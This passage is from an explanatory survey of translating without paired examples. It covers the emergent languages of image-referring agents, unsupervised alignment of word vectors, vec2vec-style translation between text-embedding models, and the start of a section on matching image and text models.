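Levy and colleagues adapted an existing system for translating languages with little available text. A neural network first learns English from a large collection of ordinary text. It then continues training on the agents' messages, which places the embeddings of the 64 symbols in the same space as those of English words. Finally, it trains on two tasks in both languages.

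*Denoising* means repairing damaged text. The program shuffles, drops or blanks out some of the words in a caption or symbols in a message, and the network has to restore the original. This teaches the network what normal captions and messages look like, but not how they correspond to each other.

*Back-translation* turns unpaired text into practice pairs. For example, one sender used the message 17 19 23 23 7 7 for a photograph of a dog on a bed with a stuffed animal. The network drafts an English translation of this message, then trains to recover the original message from the draft. It also drafts messages for real captions and trains to recover the captions. The correct answer is always a real message or caption, even if the draft is poor. As translation improves in one direction, it produces better practice pairs for the other.

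The translations are so fluent because, whenever the network is trained to write English, the target is text that a person wrote. It therefore learns to write good captions whether or not they match the messages. Neither exercise directly rewards a correct translation, and back-translation has the same weakness as any other round trip. The hope is that the easiest way for a single network to handle both languages is to match their common themes. This is more plausible here because both languages are about the same photographs.

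### The scores

| Source of messages | Receiver correct, ten images | Entropy of messages | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category game | 78.4% | 7.71 | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Category game | 70.5% | 6.78 | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Random game | 80.2% | 7.79 | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Supercategory game | 77.4% | 9.27 | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 14.34 | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | – | 5.65 | – |

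The CLIP score uses a separate model, trained on captioned images, to measure how well a translation fits the photograph itself. Real MSCOCO captions score 0.29. Translations from the inter-category game scored a little under a third of the way from the untrained agents to real captions, and those from the supercategory game less than a fifth of the way.

All four games scored much higher than the baseline on BLEU, and the inter-category game's lead over the others is larger than the reported margins of error, which are at most 0.5. But each result is an average over only three invented languages. The CLIP scores don't distinguish the games, because the margins of error, about 0.02, are larger than the differences between the scores.

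The Chinese result suggests that the translator used for the invented languages was weak. For example, it turned a Chinese caption about two zebras strolling across grassland into "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The sentence is fluent and has the right setting, but the animals and their number are wrong. The result doesn't show that the invented languages are easier to translate than Chinese, because there were only about 30,000 Chinese captions to learn from and they describe more than an agent's six symbols do.

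### How much comes from the messages?

Translations of the invented languages have similar errors. A table with a laptop and a second monitor became "A table with a laptop and a mouse." Levy and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to produce captions of a certain length, and added a likely object to reach that length. In other translations, a red and white bus became blue and white, a truck became a bus, and the dog on the bed became a child. The published examples are among the best, because the researchers chose them from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores.

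The translator has to invent so much because the messages carry much less information than a caption. In the inter-category game, the messages had an entropy of 7.71 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 210 equally common messages. (The paper doesn't state the unit, but with natural logarithms the untrained agents' figure would be impossibly high for this number of photographs.) The messages can't carry more information about the photographs than that, and a sender needs only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to single out one of ten images. A typical caption has 10 or 11 words and contains much more than eight bits, even allowing for how repetitive captions are. A faithful translation might be "probably a bus in a street", but the translator has learned to write complete captions, so it also picks a colour.

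The untrained agents don't show what a fluent caption would score if it had nothing to do with the photograph. According to the results, none of the word sequences in the baseline translations had appeared in the training text, so the translator was probably not producing normal captions at all. This makes a BLEU score of 0.07 too low a baseline. A better control would score the translations of real messages against the captions of the wrong photographs. Much of MSCOCO shows people doing a limited number of things, so a caption beginning "A man riding a" would sometimes match by luck.

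The scoring is also generous. Each photograph has five human captions, and the translation gets the score for the one it matches best. This is reasonable, since there are many good ways to describe a picture, but it also gives a generic guess five chances to overlap with a caption, which makes the absolute scores higher than they would be with one reference. The rule can't explain why trained agents did better than the baseline, because the baseline was scored the same way.

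Levy and colleagues also compared translations of languages that had developed in the same game from different random starting points. Scores for the same photographs had a correlation near zero across languages. They conclude that each pair of agents develops its own way of describing images, which may be right. If every language named the main object, we would expect photographs with one obvious object to score well each time. We would also expect stable differences between photographs if the scores came mainly from generic captions, because some photographs are more typical than others. The result might mean that the languages distinguish different features, or that BLEU on a single short sentence is mostly noise. Comparing the translations themselves would help to decide between these explanations.

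There is better evidence that the messages contain some information about objects. In a separate test with photographs that each showed a single kind of object, the researchers labelled each inter-category message with the supercategory it most often accompanied. These labels achieved an F1 score of 0.643 (1 would be perfect) across 12 supercategories. For 67% of messages, more than half of the accompanying photographs belonged to one supercategory, but the share exceeded 90% for only 23% of messages. The messages are good clues to the broad kind of object, but they might refer to something that coincides with it, such as the green background behind many animals.

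### Agents that succeed on noise

Agents can win the game without a word for anything in the picture. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, demonstrated this with a game in which both agents saw the same two images and the sender could send one of 100 symbols. The images showed 463 kinds of object, and each pair showed two different kinds. In a harder version, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two objects, so the agents could not rely on details of one picture.

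After training, the researchers replaced the images with random noise. Agents trained on identical pictures still succeeded 95% of the time, and those trained on different pictures succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise contains no objects, so the agents must have been able to use some other property.

The agents seem to have been comparing the two images. When the researchers kept the same pair of noise images but made the other one the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases. If a symbol meant "the darker one", it could apply to a beaver in one round and a bayonet in the next, so a translator that looked for a noun would never find the right one.

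Bouchacourt and Baroni also examined how the agents represented the photographs internally. They calculated the similarity between every two images in the sender's representations and in the receiver's, and found a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of similarities. The correlation between either agent's similarities and those of the vision network that supplied the images was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the vision network and −0.27 in the sender. For a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity was 0.02 in the vision network and 0.94 in the sender. The agents' representations had become more like each other while moving away from the categories people use.

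The paper concludes that the agents had not extracted any concept-level information, but the noise test can't show this, because a code that works on noise might still convey something about objects when the input is a photograph. Agents trained on different pictures succeeded 83% of the time on new pairs of that kind, so their symbols must have conveyed something that two photographs of a beaver have in common, possibly a typical colour or texture, rather than a detail of one image.

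### Why the game allows this

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that a perfect solution to the game can group completely unrelated images under one message. Suppose that the receiver knows which message the sender would use for every image. It can then rule out any distractor that would have received a different message, and has to guess only when the target and the distractor share one. With a single distractor drawn at random, the probability of that is

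Σ P(m)²

where P(m) is the share of images that receive message m. If the sender uses 100 messages equally often, the agents have to guess in 1% of rounds. The formula contains nothing about *which* images share a message, so a giraffe, a toaster and a wave could all have the same one.

The result changes if the receiver has to draw the target instead of choosing it. With squared error as the penalty, the best drawing for a message is the average of all the images that share that message. An average of dissimilar images, such as a giraffe and a toaster, is a poor match for each, so the best code groups similar images together.

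In practice, networks' messages are less arbitrary than the proof allows, because networks can't easily memorise an unrelated group of images for each message. When Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents to pick out coloured shapes, images that shared a message varied 18% less than in a random grouping of the same sizes. When they trained agents to redraw the shapes, the reduction was 48%. For handwritten digits, the figures were 31% and 64%. Yet the agents trained to pick out shapes were much better at finding the right one among 41 candidates (62% against 32%), so success in the game is a poor guide to whether its messages mean anything to people.

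Small changes to training can remove the worst shortcuts. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, repeated the noise test with a sender that saw only the target, which rules out the "darker one" strategy. When the two agents shared a vision network, they found the right noise image among 128 candidates 84.7% of the time. When the researchers cropped, blurred and recoloured each training photograph differently for the sender and the receiver, success on noise fell to 0.8%, which is chance. The agents still identified 82.2% of real photographs, down from 92.8%, so the shortcut had helped with real photographs too.

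Pretraining may also help. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), agents built from existing vision networks performed at chance on noise images. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents also used such a network, but the noise in their test seems to have bypassed it, which could explain the different result.

This evidence is mixed for Levy's agents. Their vision network had already learned to classify photographs, but the sender and receiver shared one network, as the agents that scored 84.7% did. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this sharing may limit how far their results generalise, and they report no noise test.

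### Do hard games favour angle, background and size?

In the category game, all ten photographs contain a giraffe, so a symbol for "giraffe" doesn't help tell them apart. This game produced the simplest messages, with the lowest entropy and only 56% of the available symbols used, although Levy and colleagues had expected hard games to produce detailed messages that were easier to translate. They suggest that the agents described "low-level features" such as camera angle, background and object size, which take fewer symbols to describe.

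The choice of distractors determines which distinctions a message must convey, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes in applying such games to descriptions of activations. Ben Zion and colleagues proved a related result: when distractors have different labels from the target, the best messages correspond closely to labels. This may explain why the inter-category game gave the best translations. Its distractors always came from other categories, so the human labels influenced the language even though the agents never saw them.

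But the simple messages are weak evidence for these features. The category agents also had the lowest success rate, so they may just have learned less. Their language also had the second-highest BLEU score, which is odd because captions are mainly about objects. The translator may guess objects from backgrounds, since a tennis court is a reliable sign of a tennis player. Or the messages may still distinguish objects, because the vision network had already learned to do so.

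Scores for translating English into the invented language have a similar problem. Translations scored 39.3 BLEU for the category game and 14.6 for the supercategory game, which the researchers take as evidence that simple codes are easier to translate. But in the published examples from the category game, most messages consist largely of the symbol 53, so a translator that wrote 53 in most positions would score well even if it captured little of the meaning.

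A direct test would change one property at a time, such as the background behind the same giraffe or the camera angle, and check whether the message changes. The closest recent work is *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026), which trains an image generator to recreate MSCOCO photographs from agents' messages. The generator's own prior lets it produce a plausible photograph without any information from the message, so the paper also tests random messages and one fixed message, a control that the English translations lacked. Real messages gave pictures closer to the originals, as measured by three vision models, which shows that such messages carry visual content. The method can't yet determine whether that content is the identity of objects or something else, so the hypothesis about angle, background and size remains untested.

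### Matching symbols to concepts

Before trying to translate an invented language without paired examples, it would be useful to know whether a dictionary for it exists. *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) presents a way to check this if researchers already know which concepts each message should convey. The method counts how often each invented word occurs with each concept, then finds the one-to-one matching of words to concepts with the highest total count.

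Suppose word A occurs 80 times with "blue" and 60 times with "triangle", while word B occurs 70 times with "blue" and 20 times with "triangle". Matching A with "blue" and B with "triangle" gives a total of 100. Matching A with "triangle" and B with "blue" gives 130, so the method uses the second matching, even though A occurs most often with "blue". The score is the fraction of all word uses that fit the chosen matching, so a perfect dictionary scores 1.

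The researchers used games in which the sender describes what a group of targets has in common, such as being red triangles. With one concept per message, agents that communicated about simple shapes chose correctly 84% to 87% of the time, but their words scored only 0.52 to 0.62. With four concepts per message and objects that had more attributes, the words scored 0.23 and 0.24. In one experiment with very long words, the agents were right 99.1% of the time and used 3,899 different words for 17 concepts. Almost none of these words recurred, so they could not be compiled into a useful dictionary.

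In *CtD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) later found a way to make the words match concepts. They first showed the sender 20 targets at a time that shared a single concept, such as blue objects of many shapes. The sender had to choose from a limited set of learned words, and it learned to combine them only afterwards. The matching score was perfect for simple shapes. For MSCOCO photographs, it was 0.86 with one concept and 0.64 with two. When they showed the sender only one target at a time, the match between words and concepts became nearly random.

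Coinciding features could explain this. A single photograph of a blue circle has a colour, a shape, a position and a background, and any of these can help the receiver identify it. Twenty blue objects have little in common except their colour. Levy's agents always described a single photograph, so they had no such reason to separate the object from its surroundings.

The form of the input also mattered. When the same five attributes appeared as a QR code instead of separate inputs, the agents still identified the target about 95% of the time, but their words scored only 0.17. The QR code's visible patterns no longer corresponded to the concepts.

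The better dictionaries required people to sort the targets by concept before the game began. Agents trained this way learn words for the categories that people chose. If an agent would otherwise have relied on a texture with no name, this training steers it away from that texture. That makes its language easier to read but doesn't translate the code it would have invented on its own.

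## Word vectors and text embeddings: aligning two spaces by their shape

An agent that only has to pick out a photograph needs few symbols, so its code gives a translator little structure to work with. Word vectors have much more structure. Programs learn them from text by placing words that occur in similar contexts close together, so Italian *gatto*, *cane* and *parlamento* end up arranged much like English "cat", "dog" and "parliament". If the two arrangements have nearly the same shape, a translator can align them and build a dictionary from the words that line up.

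In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that word vectors had similar arrangements even in languages as different as English and Vietnamese. They used 5,000 word pairs to work out how to map one arrangement onto the other. Conneau, Lample and colleagues did this without any word pairs in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017).

### Finding the rotation

Conneau and colleagues took vectors of 300 numbers for the 200,000 most frequent words in each language. An existing program had learned each set separately from that language's Wikipedia. Their translator was a single matrix W, which multiplies a vector in one language to give a vector in the other. They kept W close to *orthogonal*. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the cloud of words but can't stretch or bend it, so distances between words stay the same. A more flexible translator could make the two clouds overlap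 by distorting one, even if the words ended up in the wrong places.

They found W without any translation pairs by training it against a second network, called a discriminator. The discriminator receives one vector at a time and learns to tell real English vectors from Italian ones that W has moved. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting W so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Suppose the names of the months form a tight cluster in both languages. If W puts the Italian cluster where English has almost no words, the discriminator can easily recognise those vectors as Italian, so training pushes W to move them elsewhere.

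This *adversarial alignment* gets many frequent words right. Rare words are harder because the program that learned their vectors saw them in few contexts. A second step, *Procrustes alignment*, therefore uses the frequent words to make the rotation more precise. It pairs up frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours after the first rotation, which gives a dictionary of guesses. It then puts the Italian vectors from this dictionary into a matrix X and the English ones into a matrix Y, and finds the orthogonal matrix that brings them closest together:

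W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ = SVD(YXᵀ)

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and leaving out the stretch Σ gives the best W. In two dimensions, if *gatto* must turn 40° to reach "cat" and *cane* must turn 42° to reach "dog", the best single rotation is 41° (for vectors of equal length). Correct pairs in the dictionary need similar rotations, while wrong guesses need widely different ones, so W can give better translations than the dictionary used to compute it.

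Looking up the nearest English word still goes wrong in one common way. Some vectors, called *hubs*, are close to a great many others, so they turn up as the translation of words that have nothing to do with them. Conneau and colleagues corrected for this with a score called CSLS:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. r is a vector's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose an Italian word has a similarity of 0.70 to a hub and 0.65 to its correct translation, and r is 0.68 for the hub and 0.50 for the translation. If we leave out r(Wx), which is the same for both, the hub scores 0.72 and the correct translation scores 0.80.

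The table shows how often the first choice among 200,000 words was a correct translation, for 1,500 English test words.

| From English into | Adversary alone | After Procrustes | Trained on a dictionary of 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.7% | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| French | 77.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| German | 70.1% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 37.2% | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 23.4% | 32.5% | 42.7% |
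| Esperanto | 18.6% | 28.2% | 29.3% |

The best result was 83.3%, for Spanish into English. For Spanish, French and German, the method did slightly better than the one that started from a real dictionary, which is possible because the guessed dictionary can contain more than 5,000 words. Conneau and colleagues also found a way to choose the best version of W without an answer key. They calculated the average similarity between 10,000 frequent words and their supposed translations, and this average rose and fell with the true accuracy.

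Much of the success came from using Wikipedia, whose language editions cover similar subjects in similar ways. English-to-Italian accuracy was 45.1% with vectors from general web text and 66.2% with vectors from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia vectors also came from a newer algorithm, but a comparison on the same text suggested that the algorithm added only about two points.

Word vectors capture meaning from how words are used together, and some of the remaining errors reflect this. In a word-by-word translation from Esperanto, *mi* ("I") became "sorry", presumably because the two words appear in the same sentences.

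### Where the shapes stop matching

*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tests the same method on languages that Conneau and colleagues had not tried. It compares the method with a simple alternative that starts from words spelled the same in both languages, such as many names, and then applies Procrustes alignment.

| Language pair | No starting dictionary | Starting from identical spellings |
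|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

The last column shows that a useful rotation exists for Finnish, Greek and Estonian, so the failures come from not finding it. Søgaard and colleagues also report that about one run in ten for these three languages did as well as Turkish. Finnish still scored zero with vectors trained on 1.7 billion words, so more text didn't help. Shortening the vectors from 300 numbers to 40 raised Greek to 24.2%, Finnish to 15.3% and Estonian to 13.5%, but lowered Spanish to 50.3%. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) reached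 a similar diagnosis for distant pairs such as English and Japanese, where accuracy was also 0%. They concluded that the first guess was too poor for refinement to improve on, and their remedy also reduces the number of dimensions.

Using text from different domains was just as damaging. Søgaard and colleagues used parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents. English and Spanish aligned well whenever both sets of vectors came from the same source, but accuracy was close to zero when the sources differed.

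The most surprising failure came from the method used to learn the word vectors, rather than from the language or subject. The two standard methods are skip-gram, which predicts the surrounding words from a word, and CBOW, which predicts a word from its surroundings. When both languages used skip-gram, English into Spanish scored 81.9%. When the Spanish vectors came from CBOW instead, the score was 0.0%, even though those vectors did well on tests within Spanish. The shape of a cloud of vectors therefore depends on the learning method as well as the text. Attempts to align a neural network's code with something people produced may fail for the same reason, because the two will rarely have had the same training.

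Even when the method worked, the shapes matched only roughly. For each of ten samples of frequent English nouns, Søgaard and colleagues drew a graph linking each noun to its nearest neighbour, and a second graph for the Spanish translations. The two graphs had the same structure in only one sample. A looser measure of graph similarity correlated at 0.89 with accuracy across the eight language pairs above, so it may be a good guide to which languages will align. But calculating it requires known translations, so we can't use it to predict whether an undeciphered code will align.

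### From dictionaries to sentences

Full translation systems inherited these problems. Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (*When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, 2020) tested a leading system that aligned vectors for words and short phrases, turned the result into a rough translator and improved it with back-translation. They gradually made the training texts in the two languages less alike and scored the translations with BLEU.

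| Training text | French to English | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations documents with matched sentences | 29.9 | 26.9 |
| The same documents without the matching | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents in each language | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN documents in one language, web text in English | 3.9 | 0.7 |

The drop from the first row to the third is small. The collapse in the last row came from combining the two kinds of text, not from the web text itself, because systems with web text on both sides scored 22.4 and 13.8.

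Results also varied a great deal by chance. A second French run on the mismatched texts scored 17.4, where the first had scored 3.9. Marchisio and colleagues examined the induced dictionaries from ten such runs and found that five were less than 0.1% correct and the other five more than 15% correct. Repeating the alignment on the same vectors gave stable results, so the difference arose earlier, when the program learned the vectors. Even with identical text, whether the vectors can be aligned seems to depend on the random start of that learning.

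For Sinhala and Nepali, which have few translated texts and so would benefit most from such a method, the system scored 0.2 and 0.4. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) found in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* that systems with only 50,000 sentence pairs beat the best results without pairs in all ten of their translation tasks. Recent gains are modest. Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, combined several systems trained without sentence pairs and raised the average chrF score by 1.7 points for translation from English and 0.67 points for translation into English. chrF compares short sequences of characters and has a 100-point scale.

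### vec2vec: translating embeddings of whole texts

Search engines and databases often store an embedding for each document or passage. Different embedding models give the same passage different vectors, so vectors from one model can't be compared directly with those from another. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without paired examples.

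This task avoids some of the earlier difficulties, because both models process English and both learned to place similar texts close together. But passages have no equivalent of a vocabulary, so a passage in one collection may have no counterpart in the other, whereas most common English words have one in the Spanish cloud. Jha and colleagues usually trained each translator on a million passages per model, drawn from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, and no passage went to both models.

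A vec2vec translator has three parts. Each model has an input *adapter*, a small network that converts its embeddings into vectors in a *shared latent space*, a common format that belongs to neither model. A central network that both models use processes these vectors, and an output adapter for each model converts the result into that model's format. To translate an embedding from model 1 to model 2, the translator passes it through input adapter 1, the central network and output adapter 2. Using output adapter 1 instead should give back the original embedding.

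Training combines four penalties, each of which prevents a different failure:

- The *adversarial loss* uses discriminators, as Conneau and colleagues did. Some of them compare translated vectors with real ones, so that translations don't land where the target model never puts any text. Others compare the two models' vectors inside the shared space. Without these, each model could use its own corner of the space and the two would have nothing in common.
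- The *reconstruction loss* penalises any change to an embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model. This keeps the shared space from losing information.
- The *round-trip loss* penalises errors on a round trip through the other model, so that different texts don't end up with the same translation.
- The *similarity loss* requires pairs of texts to be about as similar after translation as before. If a translator swapped a passage about football with one about surgery, it might still pass a round trip, but the football passage would now be among the medical ones.

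(The formula that the paper prints for the similarity loss compares translated passages with unrelated passages from the other collection. This looks like a slip, since there is no reason for their similarities to agree.)

A translator that preserved every similarity exactly could only rotate or reflect the cloud of embeddings. Adversarial training must then find the right one from the cloud's shape, so vec2vec addresses much the same problem as Conneau and colleagues, with more flexible tools.

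For one difficult pair of models, Jha and colleagues removed the similarity loss, the round-trip loss and the discriminators in the shared space, one at a time. Each removal cut accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00. This suggests that all three are necessary. But training often fails even with every part in place, and the paper gives only one score for each removal, so some of the zeros may just be unlucky runs.

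### High accuracy, with an easy part

To score a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether it was closer to the correct target embedding than to any of the other 8,191 in a batch. They tested every pairing of five models in both directions. On new passages from the question-and-answer collection, the share of correct matches ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. They also tested the same translators on medical records. The table includes scores for untranslated embeddings.

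| Translation | Questions and answers | The same, unchanged | Medical records | The same, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTE to E5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| GTE to GTR | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

GTE, Stella and E5 all started as versions of BERT, an earlier language model, and their embeddings are still similar enough to match without translation. Six of the 20 translation directions are between these three models, so high scores in those six are not evidence for vec2vec. The other 14 directions average 0.95 on questions and answers, where unchanged embeddings score zero. For these pairs, vec2vec found a real correspondence between separate models.

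The medical results are much weaker than the range from 0.01 to 1.00 suggests, because the perfect scores are for GTE and Stella. Between models with different origins, the best score was 0.60. Translating from GTE to E5 cut the share of correct matches from 0.98 to 0.54. Some information survived even in the worst cases. From GTR to E5, the correct record ranked about 1,414th out of 8,192 on average, compared with about 4,096th for guessing. The translation probably captured the general subject of a record but not the details that distinguish it from hundreds of similar ones.

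This domain gap differs from the one that made Søgaard's dictionaries fail. Here both models embedded the same kind of text, but the translator was trained on encyclopaedia answers and tested on hospital notes. Jha and colleagues conclude that vec2vec learns translations that hold across domains. Their results on tweets support this, with scores of at least 0.80 in all but one direction, although there were only 800 candidates. The medical results, however, suggest that the translation is precise only on text similar to its training data.

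Average cosine similarity, which the paper also reports, can make a poor translation look good. Vec2vec's translations from GTE to GTR had an average similarity of 0.75 to the correct embeddings. A rival method scored 0.70 but matched almost nothing correctly. One reason is that all of a model's embeddings share a large component, so even their average is fairly close to each of them.

### Choosing the run that worked

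Like the adversarial dictionaries, vec2vec is sensitive to its random starting point. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators between two related models and 15 between two unrelated ones, changing only the random seed. Within a fixed amount of training, 14 of the translators between related models reached 80% accuracy, but only 3 of those between unrelated models did. For their main results, they trained several times and kept the best run.

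That is reasonable if the aim is to show that a translation exists. But someone without an answer key also has to recognise which run succeeded, and the paper doesn't give a rule for doing so. The average similarity that Conneau and colleagues used might help, but it may not work as well here.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, tested such a rule on simple image classifiers. Their method starts from 50 random rotations, adjusts each to maximize the overlap between the two clouds, and keeps the best one. They then used this rotation to connect the first half of one network to the second half of another. The combined network classified 96.6% of handwritten digits correctly, against 96.8% with a rotation fitted to 1,024 paired examples. On a harder set of images with 100 categories, the figures were 31.2% and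 34.5%. For word vectors and for embeddings from the image-and-caption model CLIP, the method often still needed some pairs.

### A rotation is nearly enough

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, dropped the adversary and most of the machinery. His method looks for landmarks that both clouds should contain even if they have no text in common. It starts by subtracting each model's average embedding, then proceeds as follows:

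1. Divide each cloud into 20 clusters of similar texts and find the centre of each.
2. Calculate how similar every centre is to every other centre in the same cloud.
3. Match the clusters of one cloud with those of the other so that these similarities agree as closely as possible.
4. Describe each text by its similarity to the 20 matched centres, and pair it with the average of the 50 texts in the other cloud whose descriptions are closest.
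5. Use Procrustes alignment on these approximate pairs to find a rotation, then improve it by repeatedly rotating, finding new neighbours and fitting again.

To illustrate the third step, suppose one model has clusters for sport, medicine and cooking. Sport and medicine have a similarity of 0.4, medicine and cooking 0.3, and sport and cooking 0.1. In the other model, clusters A and C have a similarity of 0.4, B and C 0.3, and A and B 0.1. C must be medicine, because it belongs to the two most similar pairs, which makes A sport and B cooking. If all three similarities were equal, every matching would fit, and the result would again be ambiguous by symmetry. With 20 clusters, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, so the program searches for a good one instead of trying them all. It repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and combines the results, so a few bad matchings have little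 effect.

Dar tested the same five models on the question-and-answer collection. His method matched 96% to 100% of texts correctly, and its worst scores were well above vec2vec's. It needed 60,000 texts instead of two million, and ran in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Results barely varied between runs, except for GTR and GTE, where the method sometimes settled on a poorer rotation with about 90% accuracy. Dar used 30 clusters for this pair, which made the problem rarer. He could tell that this change was needed because he could check the matches against the correct pairs.

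A rotation that finds the right text almost every time may still leave out much of what the embedding contains. After Dar subtracted the averages, the similarity between a rotated embedding and the correct one was only 0.49 to 0.71. At 0.5, just a quarter of the vector's squared length lies in the right direction. That is enough for matching because unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The matching score can't show whether the rest is noise, a relationship too complicated for a rotation, or a mismatch between the models' features.

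*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies mini-vec2vec to embeddings of two people's brain activity as they looked at images, again without matched samples.

### Do text models converge on one shape?

Jha and colleagues explain their results with a strong form of the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the original hypothesis in 2024, arguing that capable models increasingly represent the world in the same way. The strong form adds that this common structure can be learned and is enough to translate between models' representations without paired examples. Jha and colleagues state it for networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of input, such as text, but with different architectures and training data.

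The failure to align skip-gram with CBOW vectors showed that the condition about objectives matters, and there is also some theoretical support for it. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn by predicting one part or view of an input from another. It proves that, in an idealised setting, separately trained networks learn the same embedding up to a rotation if their training examples link the same states of the world. If the links differ, the size of the difference limits how far apart the embeddings can be.

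But a translator without pairs also has to *find* the rotation. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, prove that when the distances between data points are the same in both models, the correct alignment is unique only if the data have no symmetry. If points are spread evenly over a sphere, for example, they look the same after every rotation, so the correct one can't be identified. If the points are denser around one spot, that spot has to line up in both spaces, but the sphere can still rotate around it. A second dense spot of a different size prevents that rotation, leaving a mirror image as the only other possible alignment. A third, off the mirror's plane, rules out the mirror image too.

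Syrota and colleagues show that almost any distribution has enough irregularities to determine the alignment, and that a tiny change can remove a symmetry. A very slight irregularity would presumably take a lot of data to detect. Many text-embedding models use *contrastive* training, which pulls related texts together and pushes the rest apart until they cover the sphere as evenly as possible. If this training fully succeeded, the embeddings would look the same from every angle, and no method could align them without pairs. vec2vec and its successors therefore rely on the unevenness that remains after training.

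It is also unclear how similar the shapes of different models' embedding spaces are. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, compared distances between the same texts in embeddings from Mistral and OpenAI. The two models' distances had a correlation above 0.8 for texts that were close together, but nearly zero for distant texts. Because the embeddings had similar neighbourhoods but different overall layouts, the paper's method matches texts through their neighbours instead of using one mapping for the whole cloud. The method needed 15 to 30 known pairs to start. With 15, it recovered over 90% of the matches in one collection of financial questions, even though the two models had embedded only partly overlapping sets of texts.

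*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models more generally. It reports that the way researchers measure similarity can by itself make larger networks look more alike. After correcting for this, it finds little evidence that overall layouts converge, but models still agree about which items are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that such comparisons often fail to separate agreement about which items are related from agreement about exact distances.

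These findings seem to conflict with Dar's success, since his method begins with the similarities between distant clusters. This may be because each cluster centre averages more than a thousand texts, which cancels much of the disagreement about individual texts. His five models may also be more alike than the models from Mistral and OpenAI are. Either way, the strong hypothesis has good support for a handful of English embedding models on encyclopaedic text, but much less support for other models or kinds of text.

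### The translation is still a vector

These text-embedding methods all output vectors, not sentences. vec2vec converts 768 numbers from one model into 768 numbers in another model's format, which are no more readable on their own. Even a perfect translation is informative only if people can already interpret the second model's space. People can interpret it here because they can run that model on any text and learn which regions correspond to which subjects.

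Because embeddings can be translated from an unfamiliar space into a familiar one, a leaked collection may reveal sensitive information about the original texts, even to someone who has never had access to the model that produced the embeddings.

The choice of target also limits what a reader can learn. Suppose the source model separates sarcastic reviews from sincere ones and the target model doesn't. A sarcastic review's translated vector would probably still be closest to the right review among 8,192, because the product and the complaint are enough to identify it. The sarcasm would be lost even if the matching score were perfect.

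## Images and words: coarse categories match, fine detail does not

Converting an *image* model's embeddings into a text model's format would let us look up the caption or category name closest to each photograph. This is harder than converting between two text models, because an image model learns from pixels and a language model learns from words. These *modalities*, or kinds of input, are connected only through the world that people photograph and write about.

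Image models and language models may have similar structure. An image model trained without text usually places cats closer to dogs than to planes, and so does a language model trained without images. If most such distances match, a program might be able to name the image model's categories without any captioned photographs.

### Matching by distances alone

Suppose an image model has sorted photographs into three unnamed groups, which are in fact cats, dogs and planes. We measure the distance between every two groups in the image model, and between every two names in a language model:

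| Distance between | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat and plane | 0.9 | 0.95 |
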